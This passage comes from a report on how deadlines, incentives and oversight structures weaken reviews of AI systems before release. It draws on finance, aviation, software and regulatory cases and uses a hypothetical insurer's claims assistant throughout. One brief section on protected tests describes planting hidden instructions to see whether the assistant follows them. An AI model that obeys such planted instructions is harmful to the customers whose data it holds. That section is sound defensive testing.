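An insurer faces the same problem if it hires an outside firm to test its assistant and lets the claims department choose the firm. A firm that fails the assistant may not get the next contract. Something similar could happen inside the company if the department can choose between a full review, a pilot and a low-risk tier. But a security team on a fixed salary loses no income by refusing a system, so it is closer to the stations that tested their own vehicles. Its members may still worry about their careers.

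Competition does not always lead to worse conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* summarises research by Jie Chen and colleagues, who found less misconduct at companies facing more competition. Misconduct also fell after large tariff cuts exposed industries to foreign rivals, so it is less likely that the link exists only because honest companies ended up in competitive markets. Companies under more competitive pressure also spent more on safety and had fewer injuries.

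The two findings may differ because of what customers want. A driver with a faulty car wants it to pass inspection, even though other people will breathe the fumes. In many other markets, customers leave a company they catch behaving badly. If that explanation is right, competition could push an insurer to test carefully for faults its customers would notice, such as a letter addressed to the wrong person, and to neglect those they can't see.

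### A risk model that JPMorgan approved in a hurry

None of these studies followed a company as it reviewed a model. JPMorgan, the largest US bank, published a detailed account of one such review after it went wrong. In early 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a huge portfolio of bets on corporate debt. In January the office exceeded the bank's limit on its value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day.

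The office had been developing a new model that would produce a lower estimate of its risk. A separate Model Review Group had to approve the model, and did so on 30 January. The office's measured risk fell by about half. In April the bank reported average measured risk of $67 million for the first quarter, but in May it went back to the old model and restated the figure as $129 million. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost about $6 billion.

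The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the person who built the model had never developed one of this kind. Staff ran it by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. The reviewers knew this and called the process error-prone, but approved the model with a plan to automate it later. They also did only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with what actually happened.

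One spreadsheet was supposed to measure how much a rate had moved by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it mistakenly divided by their sum. For a rise from 100 to 110, it gave 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105). Every movement looked half as large as it was, which made the portfolio look less volatile. A reviewer who worked through a few examples by hand would have found the mistake.

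The task force also reported some evidence that pressure from the office had made the reviewers work faster, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. This evidence is better than any in the public record of AI failures, because investigators had the reviewers' emails, the date of approval and a commercial reason for wanting approval quickly. They still wrote "may" because nobody could repeat the review without the pressure.

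The risk model did not make the losing trades at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, and an accurate one might not have stopped them. US Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers who ignored those warnings could also have ignored a warning from an accurate model.

People at an insurer would recognize much of this. An independent group reviewed the bank's model, a business unit had an urgent reason to want it, and the approval came with conditions that nobody enforced. The bank had instructions, because less than ten months earlier federal regulators had asked banks for "effective challenge" in their guidance on models, SR 11-7. The bank's back-testing also resembled the insurer's test on 2,000 old claims.

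JPMorgan's traders benefited from the model's mistake because the lower estimate let them keep their positions. The insurer's problem is easier in this respect, since claims handlers gain little from an assistant that misreads documents. But the insurer's fault is harder to find. A reviewer can find and correct a wrong formula in a spreadsheet, but a language model that misreads translated claims has no such line to check, so only testing would reveal the fault.

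### Knight Capital's missing second check

Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new trading programme that morning, and Knight had written software to take part. A technician had copied the new code to seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the last one, according to a 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

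The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a signal that had once switched that function on, so the server began sending orders without recognising when they had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent the market enough orders for more than four million trades.

Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check an installation, and no second person checked this one. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned an error. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

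The SEC's order describes missing procedures at Knight, and a firm that had never required a second check would probably have skipped it even without the launch date set by the exchange. The case is therefore weak evidence about the effects of time pressure. It is better evidence of how quick the missing check can be, since comparing the code on eight servers takes minutes.

An AI review can fail at the same point. The insurer's security team might test one version of the assistant while the IT department installs another, or gives it wider access than the test version had, so someone has to repeat a few tests on the installed system. Losses would grow as quickly only if the assistant acted by itself. If a handler reads each letter, a fault spreads only as fast as the handlers work, but an assistant that can approve payments by itself could make thousands of mistakes in a morning.

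### Pressure on Boeing's own certifiers

Aircraft makers do part of the safety regulator's work themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets selected Boeing employees, who remain on Boeing's payroll, approve designs on its behalf. Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, when it was certifying its 737 MAX in a race with a new Airbus model. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of those who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

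Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The survey doesn't connect the pressure to that software. The respondents worked on various parts of various aircraft, and those who felt pressured may not have given in. "Undue pressure" is also open to interpretation, as is the pressure to approve AI that managers reported to Trend Micro. But Boeing asked the people who did the checking, and had no product to sell them. It also had the answers almost two years before the first crash, when it could still have investigated which approvals worried them.

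An insurer could put the same two questions to its privacy officer, testers and analysts every year, but in a team of six the answers would hardly be anonymous, and given the 29%, some people might not answer honestly. Boeing's employees could also rely on a regulator, which had to certify the aircraft before airlines could fly it, while most of the insurer's reviewers have only the company's own rule to rely on.

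### Did any study find that time pressure did no harm?

In *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) followed 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients at a US teaching hospital between 2003 and 2006. They measured how full the unit was during each patient's stay and how much fuller than usual it had been in the week before the patient arrived.

A full unit had no clear effect on deaths in the hospital. The estimate pointed toward fewer deaths, but it was so uncertain that the study could have missed an increase of about a third in the odds of death when the unit was ten percentage points fuller. Staff coped partly by sending patients home sooner, which raised the risk of death in the following month by less than one in 1,000.

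A long busy spell was more dangerous. For patients who arrived after a week in which the unit had run ten points above its usual level, the risk of dying in the hospital was about two percentage points higher, against an average of 6.8%. This estimate is also rough because it relies on fewer than 200 deaths at one hospital.

Kc and Terwiesch also timed 17,000 trips by the porters who move patients around the hospital. Porters walked faster when more requests came in, but slowed down after about four hours of unusually heavy work. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* reports a similar limit. Staff made up for a high workload until the hospital became too full, and after that patients stayed longer.

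If reviewers behave like hospital staff, the insurer could get through two hectic weeks after a storm without much damage, but not four months at the same pace. The comparison is limited because surgical staff see a patient every day and can correct a colleague's mistake, while a tester hands in one report. Hospital staff also worked harder under load, whereas a tester given 22 hours instead of 40 may test less and go home at the usual time.

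Another reassuring case is the software company whose engineers doubled their output, where He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Patent examiners also recovered somewhat. After nine or more years at grade GS-14, their grant rate was over five percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade, perhaps because they had learned to find good grounds for refusal faster.

These results are probably more common than the published record suggests, since studies that find no effect are harder to publish. None of the researchers randomly assigned reviewers different amounts of time. Their findings also don't rule out that some reviews are longer than necessary, and that a company could cut a few hours from them without losing anything.

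The patent office is the only one of these examples where time was cut in small enough steps to check whether examiners had slack, and there was little sign that they did. For AI inventions, the first promotion cut an examiner's time from 45 hours to just under 40. The grant rate across all fields rose by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points after that promotion, although the estimate relies mostly on examiners who had waited longer than usual for it.

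## Is a shorter review always less safe?

Patent examiners who got less time seem to have searched less thoroughly. But a company can also shorten a review by cutting days when nobody is working on it. At the insurer, choosing a risk tier takes several days mainly because the risk officer has to wait for a meeting. The accuracy test starts only after the vendor has had three weeks to answer its questionnaire, although the privacy officer finishes after two weeks. The analysts could start a week earlier and still run every test, but they would waste that week if the vendor's answers ruled the product out.

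Critics of slow reviews make bolder claims than this, and some of them have data.

### Approval boards and software failures

Many companies have a change advisory board, a committee that approves software changes before release. Research by DORA, a group at Google Cloud that studies software delivery, suggests that these boards do little good. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people, recruited through mailing lists, social media and referrals from other respondents.

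Respondents to a DORA survey reported how often their organisation released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, what share of changes failed, and how long it took to restore service afterwards. DORA used the answers to sort respondents into four groups. In the lowest group, 46–60% of changes typically failed, compared with 0–15% in the other three.

Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with fewer failures. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* quotes a similar result from *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, which used survey data from 2014 to 2017. DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release many at once,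 and a large release does more damage when it fails.

The 2.6 figure is less impressive than it looks, because two of the four measures are about speed and a board slows releases almost by definition. The lack of a link between boards and failures is more interesting, but a survey taken at one moment could hide a real benefit. Suppose 30% of changes fail at troubled companies and 20% at others. If every troubled company sets up a board, and the boards cut the failure rate to 20%, the survey will find the same rate with and without a board. This could well have happened, since DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals.

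The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, looked at financial firms' technology changes in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. Firms presumably approved the emergency changes faster, so this is some evidence that a quick review can be safe. The FCA thought firms might have been more alert to the risks in an emergency.

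HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) adds that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the FCA examined, and that some boards had never rejected one. A high approval rate is reasonable if most changes are sound, but a board that never rejects anything may not be checking much. However, Regulation Tomorrow reports that firms with longer-established governance arrangements had more successful changes.

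These findings fit together if boards help with risky changes and waste time on the rest. In Forrester's *The New Change Management*, good change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not. There are also signs that haste does harm. In the *2017 State of DevOps Report*, the weakest teams were releasing faster than a year earlier but failing more often. Puppet and DORA, which produced the report, suspected that pressure to release had made these teams neglect quality.

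The results apply only partly to AI. DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and somebody has to repair it. By that measure, the insurer's assistant could wrongly refuse translated claims for a year and have a failure rate of zero. Frequent small releases work well for ordinary software because a crash shows up within minutes and engineers can restore the old version. The insurer could also restore the old version of its assistant, but customers would already have received the refusal letters.

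DORA also studied who approves a change, not how long testing takes, so its results support cancelling a meeting much more than they support cutting a security test from 40 hours to 22. In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA recommends replacing outside approval with review by colleagues, automated tests and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. The insurer already reruns a fixed set of old claims, so it could easily add more automated tests. Review by colleagues is riskier, since a colleague in the claims department has the same savings target as the manager who wants the release.

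### Staff who will not wait

While a company reviews one AI tool, its staff may use another. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, argues in *The Framework of No* that security teams create shadow AI (tools staff use for work without their employer's approval) when they ban everything or leave requests unanswered for months. Staff still have to keep up, so they use personal accounts that nobody oversees.

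If he is right, a careful review can cause the leaks it is meant to prevent. Suppose 30 of the insurer's 300 handlers each paste five claim files a week into a public chatbot until they get the approved assistant. Over a 17-week review and rollout, they would paste in 2,550 files.

Three surveys from 2025 and 2026, all by companies that sell related products, found that shadow AI is common. BlackFog (2026), which sells software to stop data leaving a company, found that 60% of staff thought unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped them work faster or meet deadlines. UpGuard (2025) sells tools for managing cyber risk. TrustedTech, which resells Microsoft's cloud software, ends *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security* by recommending its own assessment for companies adopting Copilot.

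| Survey | Who answered | Used unapproved AI | Difference by seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US staff at companies with more than 500 employees | 49% | 69% of top executives put speed above privacy or security, against 37% of administrative staff |
| UpGuard | 1,020 UK and US employees, and 542 security leaders in several countries | About 80% of employees, 90% of security leaders | Executives had the highest regular use |
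| TrustedTech | 2,001 UK and US employees | 48% | 65% of decision-makers, against 31% of staff below them |

All three companies profit when employers worry about shadow AI, and the gap between 48% and 80% suggests that the results depend heavily on the wording or the sample. But *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a separate global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy.

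Senior leaders seem to break the rules more often, though the evidence is mixed. CIO Dive reports that in UpGuard's data, junior staff and mid-level managers were the most likely to use unapproved tools at all, while executives were the most likely to use them regularly. Greg Pollock, UpGuard's head of research, told ChannelBuzz.ca that executives and AI experts feel they have the authority to "exempt themselves from the rules". A faster review might not change their behavior. In TrustedTech's survey, 37% of decision-makers said they would keep using AI even if their employer banned it and they faced disciplinary action, compared with 19% of those below them.

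The surveys are weak evidence that slow reviews lead staff to use unapproved tools. Decision-makers told TrustedTech that they used these tools because their access to approved ones was limited (29%), because the unapproved ones were more efficient (28%), or because they worried about their employer seeing how much they used AI (24%). Slow approval was not among the top five reasons, although it could be one cause of limited access. Some staff may not know the rules. At a software organisation described in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), 59 of 65 respondents knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details.

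Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations. Staff were using unapproved AI tools before these organisations offered approved ones, and continued afterwards. Only one organisation reported no such use, and it had blocked unapproved tools early and comprehensively. That case contradicts Lee's view that bans fail, unless its staff were using AI on their own phones.

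The security company Netskope measured actual traffic, which is better evidence than asking people what they use. Over a year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share with company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. Approved tools do seem to draw people away from unapproved ones. But the number of AI users also tripled, so for every 78 people using personal accounts at the start, there were about 141 a year later. Recorded cases of users sending sensitive data to AI tools doubled.

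The insurer could act on Lee's warning without shortening the test of its claims assistant. It could quickly approve a general chatbot that has no access to claim files, give handlers company accounts for it, and tell them what they may paste in. Some handlers would still break the rules, but fewer would do so for lack of an approved tool.

### When delay costs lives

Waiting can also hurt people whom a good system would have helped. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

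Suppose a screening programme without AI misses 100 cancers a year that appear before the woman's next screening. At a detection rate of 73.8%, it finds about 282 others. In the trial, cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, so with AI the programme would miss 88 and, at a detection rate of 80.5%, find about 363. If it delayed the AI by 17 weeks, it would find about 27 fewer cancers at screening, and about four of those would appear before the next screening.

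Those four women are the best argument against an unnecessary delay, but the estimate of four is uncertain. The 12% difference was not statistically significant, so the true number could be zero. The other 23 cancers might be found at a later screening, perhaps at a worse stage, or might never have caused harm.

However, hospitals know about this benefit only because researchers compared the system with ordinary screening in a randomised trial, then waited to see which cancers each method had missed. Before the trial, a hospital that rushed to adopt the system could not have known whether it was saving patients or giving them a worse test. Hospitals that adopted Epic's sepsis model early could also have argued that delay would harm patients, but that model later missed many patients with sepsis.

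Good evidence from elsewhere justifies a shorter local review. A hospital with similar patients and equipment doesn't need to repeat a trial of 106,000 women. It could run the AI on its own past images for a few weeks and look for results far from the published ones. Women in one arm of the trial also received AI-supported screening while the researchers were still collecting evidence, so the testing didn't deny AI to everyone.

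### Utah's first hundred patients

A staged release, like the insurer's start with ten handlers, might also replace some of the testing before release. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in Utah in which its AI writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

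This has advantages over a long test in advance. The AI meets actual patients, who describe their skin in ways that no tester would think of. The first stage also takes little physician time and is fairly safe. If a physician needs three minutes to check each prescription, 100 take five hours, and a patient gets a wrong one only if the physician misses the AI's error.

The number of patients in each stage limits which faults are likely to appear. A fault that affects one patient in 200 has a 39% chance of occurring at least once in the first 100 patients and a 92% chance in the first 500. A fault that affects one patient in 5,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring in the first 500. From the 101st patient on, the physician may also not find an error until the patient has started treatment.

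That may be acceptable for acne creams, because patients can usually stop using them. But even this pilot relies partly on a check made in advance, because someone limited Nolla's AI to a short list of topical treatments before the first patient arrived. That limit rules out many dangerous mistakes that the stages might never catch.

The insurer could copy the design by having a senior handler decide each of the first 100 claims before seeing the assistant's draft. But only about five of those claims would be translated. At an error rate of 14%, the assistant would have a 47% chance of getting all five right, and the insurer might then loosen supervision before the problem appeared. The test on old claims included 100 translated ones and put no customer at risk, so it is better for finding faults that affect a small group.

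A staged release can replace some advance testing if the company counts cases separately for each group that might be treated differently, and if bad results stop the next stage. Some software teams enforce this with an error budget, a limit on failures, and pause releases when they exceed it. Nolla's stages are part of a pilot that the state approved, so the company probably can't skip one to get back on schedule. At the insurer, the executive who promised the savings might be able to skip a stage.

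### Do companies already move slowly enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that companies will rush AI into their most important work. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but through ordinary organisations. They argue that organisations adopt such technologies slowly, especially where mistakes would be serious, and that a company using AI for consequential work has a commercial reason to make it safe.

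Companies may be slow to let AI refuse claims even though, by Netskope's figures, the number of AI users tripled in a year. Letting AI refuse claims is a much bigger step than typing a question into a chatbot, which companies may be quick to do.

Whether safety is profitable depends on who is harmed, as in the example of the two rival insurers. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest where customers notice a fault and can leave or sue, and weaker in cases like Rite Aid's, where most of the harm fell on people the cameras wrongly flagged.

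In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they criticise people who treat existing procedures as fixed. Their example is drug development. AI may speed up discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so they think the next question is whether testing itself can become faster and more efficient.

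The case for shorter reviews is most persuasive when it is a case for better tests rather than fewer. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, applies this argument to companies' approval chains and risk frameworks. He thinks some exist for good reasons and others are "habit wearing a compliance badge". He concedes that a company that redesigns its controls quickly may break some it later wishes it had kept, but adds that doing nothing isn't neutral, because the tools arrive anyway.

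It is hard to tell whether a review step is useful or just a habit by counting how often it changes a decision. A board that has never rejected a release may be useless, or teams may prepare more carefully because they know they will face it. A company could find out by removing the step for a random half of its low-risk systems, then testing a sample from each half. If the systems that skipped the step had no more faults than the others, the company could drop it for all low-risk systems.

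### Faults that a company can and cannot undo

A company can safely wait until after release to find a fault if somebody will notice it soon and the company can fix it. Many faults meet only one of these conditions.

| Fault | Would somebody notice soon? | Could the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant crashes | Yes, within minutes | Yes, by restoring the old version |
| A draft is clumsy or leaves out a detail | Yes, if handlers read the drafts | Yes, before the letter goes out |
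| The assistant wrongly refuses a claim | Often not | Partly; the insurer can pay later, but the customer may have gone without a car |
| The assistant treats one group unfairly | Rarely, from single letters | Partly; the insurer can reopen claims, but it may already have broken the law |
| A medical report reaches a stranger | Perhaps | No |
| A patient gets a dangerous drug | Sometimes, once the patient is ill | No, if the injury is permanent |

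Aikido's survey found that many companies stop or roll back AI projects, but withdrawing a system only prevents further harm. After thieves copied companies' data through the Drift chatbot, the companies could replace their passwords and keys, but they could not get the copies back.

Wrong decisions are the hardest category, because a company can correct many of them if it finds them. Suppose the insurer releases its assistant to all 300 handlers, who send 12,000 letters a week. If one in twenty letters is about a translated claim and the assistant gets 14% of those wrong, 84 customers a week get a wrong letter. If one in ten of them complains, the insurer receives about eight of these complaints a week, mixed in with all its others.

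If somebody spots the pattern after six weeks, about 500 customers will have received a wrong letter. To find them, the insurer has to reopen all 3,600 translated claims from that period, which takes 1,200 hours at 20 minutes each. Some of the customers may already have borrowed money or missed a deadline to appeal. The four-week accuracy test would have found the same fault before any customer received a wrong letter.

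The insurer could therefore wait for a staged release to catch clumsy wording and minor technical faults, as long as handlers read the drafts and engineers can switch the assistant off. It could also wait until the first stage to catch some ordinary wrong decisions if a senior handler decides each claim independently before the letter goes out. It would still need to check before release whether the assistant can leak personal data, break the law or cause physical harm, because switching it off afterwards would not undo the damage.

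## What keeps a review effective under pressure?

Agreeing in a quiet month to test an assistant for data leaks before release is easier than keeping that agreement when the launch is late and the savings are already in the budget. Several safeguards can help companies keep such agreements, but most have only indirect evidence behind them, and a determined executive can probably get around any of them.

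### Authority to halt

A reviewer with authority to halt can stop a release without the consent of those who want it. At the insurer, the chief risk officer could hold this power, and the testers, privacy officer and analysts would report to that officer instead of to the head of claims. Their findings would then be harder to overrule, because the head of claims would have to convince someone who gains nothing from the savings before releasing the assistant with a 14% error rate on translated claims. Analysts could also write "do not release" without annoying the person who sets their pay.

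The New York garages offer some support for this, since those with no customers to please were no more lenient when they had competitors nearby. But at NASA, the manager who had imposed the launch constraint could waive it without senior managers knowing. So lifting a halt should require a second person's approval, and the board should be told.

Executives can defeat this safeguard by penalizing people who use it. Half of the technology leaders in EY's poll said their governance leaders could halt a project alone, but a chief risk officer who halts three releases in a year may lose the job. The insurer could require the board to approve any dismissal of the officer. Even then, the officer could halt only the systems they know about.

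### Review hours that grow with requests

The insurer can tie the review budget to the number of requests so that tests don't get shorter as requests rise. To keep 40-hour reviews and the half-month turnaround, the team needs 40 hours for each expected request, plus a fixed reserve of 80 hours to catch up after difficult reviews. An increase from twelve requests a month to twenty would add 320 hours a month, so an executive who orders more AI projects can see how much review time they will require.

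Patent examiners granted more patents when they had less time, which is a good reason to protect reviewers' hours. Nobody has published a test of a protected budget of review hours at a company deploying AI.

The reserve is the part a company is most likely to cut. At 12 requests a month, it is a seventh of the team's time, and to a finance department it looks like idle time. Without it, the queue would keep growing. Hiring takes months, so after a sudden AI mandate the company may have to limit how many systems are under review at once and let executives choose which go first. The company should pay for reviews centrally, because a department that has to pay for its own has another reason not to submit a system.

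### Tests that no deadline can waive

A company can keep a few tests intact even when it shortens the rest. The insurer might always test whether the assistant reveals other customers' files, follows hidden instructions or changes records it should only read, and measure how often it is wrong for each large group of claimants. Tests this basic would probably have revealed Rite Aid's false matches and most of the other faults in the public record.

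The rule has to specify the size of each test as well as its name, because testers could report "no successful attacks" after a small test or a large one. If they plant 60 hidden instructions and none works, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 5%, but if they plant only ten, it could be as high as 26%.

In a real emergency, the insurer can release a more limited system rather than cut back on testing. After a storm, it could give handlers a version that receives only the text they paste in and has no access to claim files. The testers could check that version in a day or so.

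If the list works, managers may start to treat the protected tests as the whole review, or add a test after every incident until the list is so long that they need waivers again. A vendor that learns the 60 instructions can block those and little else, so the testers should change them each time.

### Exceptions that run out

A company that allows exceptions can write down which check is missing, what limits apply in the meantime, when the exception ends and which executive accepted the risk. The insurer's IT department could also set the assistant's access to expire the day the exception ends, so that the tool shuts off instead of staying on if everybody forgets about it.

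NASA's six waivers also suggest that each renewal should need a more senior signature than the last. The head of claims might sign for the first 60 days and the chief risk officer for the next 60, and then the board would decide. If a signer leaves, their successor should have two weeks to accept the risk or let the exception lapse.

An exception's expiry date can fail as a safeguard if the tool has become too useful to switch off. Executives are unlikely to take an assistant away from 300 handlers because a date has passed, so an exception should cover only a few handlers from the start. Requiring a signature also becomes a weaker check if one person signs forty exceptions a year and never faces any consequences. The board could ask how many exceptions are open and how old the oldest one is.

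### Contracts that cover new features

The insurer needs to know about changes to bundled features before they arrive. Its software contracts could require 60 days' written notice of any new AI function, model or subprocessor, and require the vendor to leave it off until the insurer turns it on. After three weeks for the questionnaire, 39 days would remain for testing. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advises employers to ask vendors how they test for bias and to get contractual assurances on discrimination and data.

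Colorado will require part of this from 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, including changes to default settings, "within a reasonable time". But developers can give notice after the update and don't need the deployer to opt in. The duty also covers only systems that the developer sells or sets up for decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, so it would not normally cover an assistant that summarises meetings.

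A small company probably can't change Microsoft's standard terms, but it can name one person to read vendors' notices and switch off anything nobody has checked. Without that person, the notices will go unread even if the contract is good.

### Pay and targets

The safeguards so far restrain people who have a reason to hurry. A company can also weaken that reason, but a small penalty isn't enough. Suppose the head of claims gets a $50,000 bonus for meeting the savings target and loses $5,000 for skipping a required test. If skipping the test is the only way to meet the target, the head of claims still comes out $45,000 ahead by skipping it. A stricter rule would exclude savings from any system released without a required test, so that skipping the test earns nothing. Similarly, a mandate to use AI could count only the use of tools that have passed review.

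Caskey and Ozel found that injuries rose less where managers had more to lose from them, which suggests that such incentives can work. No comparable study of AI reviews exists.

Cutting pay for every reported incident could easily backfire. The engineers Repenning and Sterman studied hid defects because they feared punishment, and the risk of losing a bonus might have the same effect. It seems safer to reward teams for completing tests and reporting faults before release, though they could report trivial faults to earn more.

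### How an error budget works

Site reliability engineering, a way of running large online services that Google developed, has a rule that settles in advance most of the argument over whether to release. Engineers first set a target for how often the service must work. A target of 99.9% over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, allows 43.2 minutes of failure, called the error budget. Developers can release new features only while some of this budget remains.

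O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* describes a conflict between product developers, who want to change things quickly, and the people who keep the service running, who want it stable. Agreeing on a number beforehand resolves this conflict, because the two groups don't have to argue about caution before each release.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a rule for an invented game service at Google. The rule counts failed requests instead of minutes, so a service that receives a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. If 1,200 requests fail in one hour, releases can stop for about four weeks, because those failures stay in the count that long. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget also requires a written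 analysis and at least one top-priority fix.

Managers can still bend the rule. In Thurgood's example, disputes about the calculation or the response go to the chief technology officer, who may want the release. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort and suggests ways to avoid one, such as moving some of a team's time from features to reliability. But by then measurements have shown that the service missed its target, and anyone who wants to keep releasing has to justify it.

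### What an insurer could count

A server can record its own failed requests, but a letter that wrongly refuses a claim looks like any other, so the insurer would have to check a sample for errors. Senior handlers from outside the claims department could decide a random set of recent claims again without seeing the original decisions. The limits below are illustrative.

| What to count every four weeks | Most allowed | What happens above the limit |
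|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in 400 random claims | 27 | No new handlers or types of claim |
| Wrong decisions in 100 random translated claims | 9 | Humans decide translated claims alone |
| Personal data sent to the wrong person | 0 | The assistant loses access to claim files |

The first limit is set above 20, which is 5% of 400, to allow for chance. An assistant that gets 5% of claims wrong would exceed it in about one period in twenty, and one that gets 8% wrong would exceed it in about four periods in five. The separate sample is needed because 400 random claims would include only about 20 translated ones. With 100 translated claims, an assistant that gets 14% of them wrong would exceed the limit for that sample about nine times in ten. At 20 minutes a claim, checking both samples takes about 167 hours, or roughly a third of one percent of the time 300 handlers work in four weeks.

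Site reliability engineers consider perfect reliability the wrong target for almost everything, but *Tenets of SRE* makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. A limit of zero may also be right for leaked medical reports, since the insurer can't get them back. But that limit gives staff a reason to keep quiet about a leak, so the insurer would also have to search its logs for leaks.

The AI version needs a different response from Google's. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so stopping changes prevents many of them. But an assistant that misreads translated claims will keep misreading them if the insurer only stops updating it, so the insurer has to cut back its use of the assistant. An error budget also cannot replace the tests before release, because it counts failures only once real customers receive letters.

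### European duties, sixteen months late

A company can abandon any of these rules that it adopted voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act would make some of them compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Deployers must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or basic rights. Before first use, public bodies and some companies, including lenders that use AI for credit scoring, must assess how the system could affect people's rights.

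These duties were set to start on 2 August 2026. The regulation that postponed them is dated 24 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and took effect on 27 July, six days before they would have started. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The new timetable applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include the deployers' duties, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

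Even in 2028, the insurer's claims assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. A home and car insurer would have to meet these duties for a hiring tool, but for its claims letters it would still depend mainly on its own rules and on insurance and data protection law.

### Colorado drops the internal review

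Colorado came closer than any other US state to requiring a broad internal review. Its 2024 AI law would have required risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*. The state replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a move from internal governance to transparency and consumer rights.

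From 1 January 2027, a company that uses AI to influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans or housing must tell people so. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the AI's role. Those affected can then correct wrong data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Insurers that follow Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business, but not when they hire staff.

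The law defines human review quite strictly. The reviewer must have training, look at the underlying evidence, have the authority to overrule the system and not simply default to its answer. A recruiter who spends twenty seconds on each application and nearly always agrees with the ranking would probably fail that test. California's new rules, which start on the same day, cover only systems that replace human decisions, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. A company can avoid them if a person understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision. This gives companies a reason to carry out a real human check, or at least to appear to do so.

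Enforcement in Colorado is uncertain. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before facing enforcement, unless the violation can't be corrected or was knowing or repeated. The AI developer xAI sued over the earlier law, and LawFuel reports that the resulting pause in enforcement covers the new one too. The pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI will file only once the state has finished its rules. The state was still holding hearings on those rules in October 2026.

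The frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois place duties on companies that develop the most powerful models. A deployer can read the safety frameworks those developers must publish, but the laws do not require the deployer to test anything.

### Liability for a vendor's system

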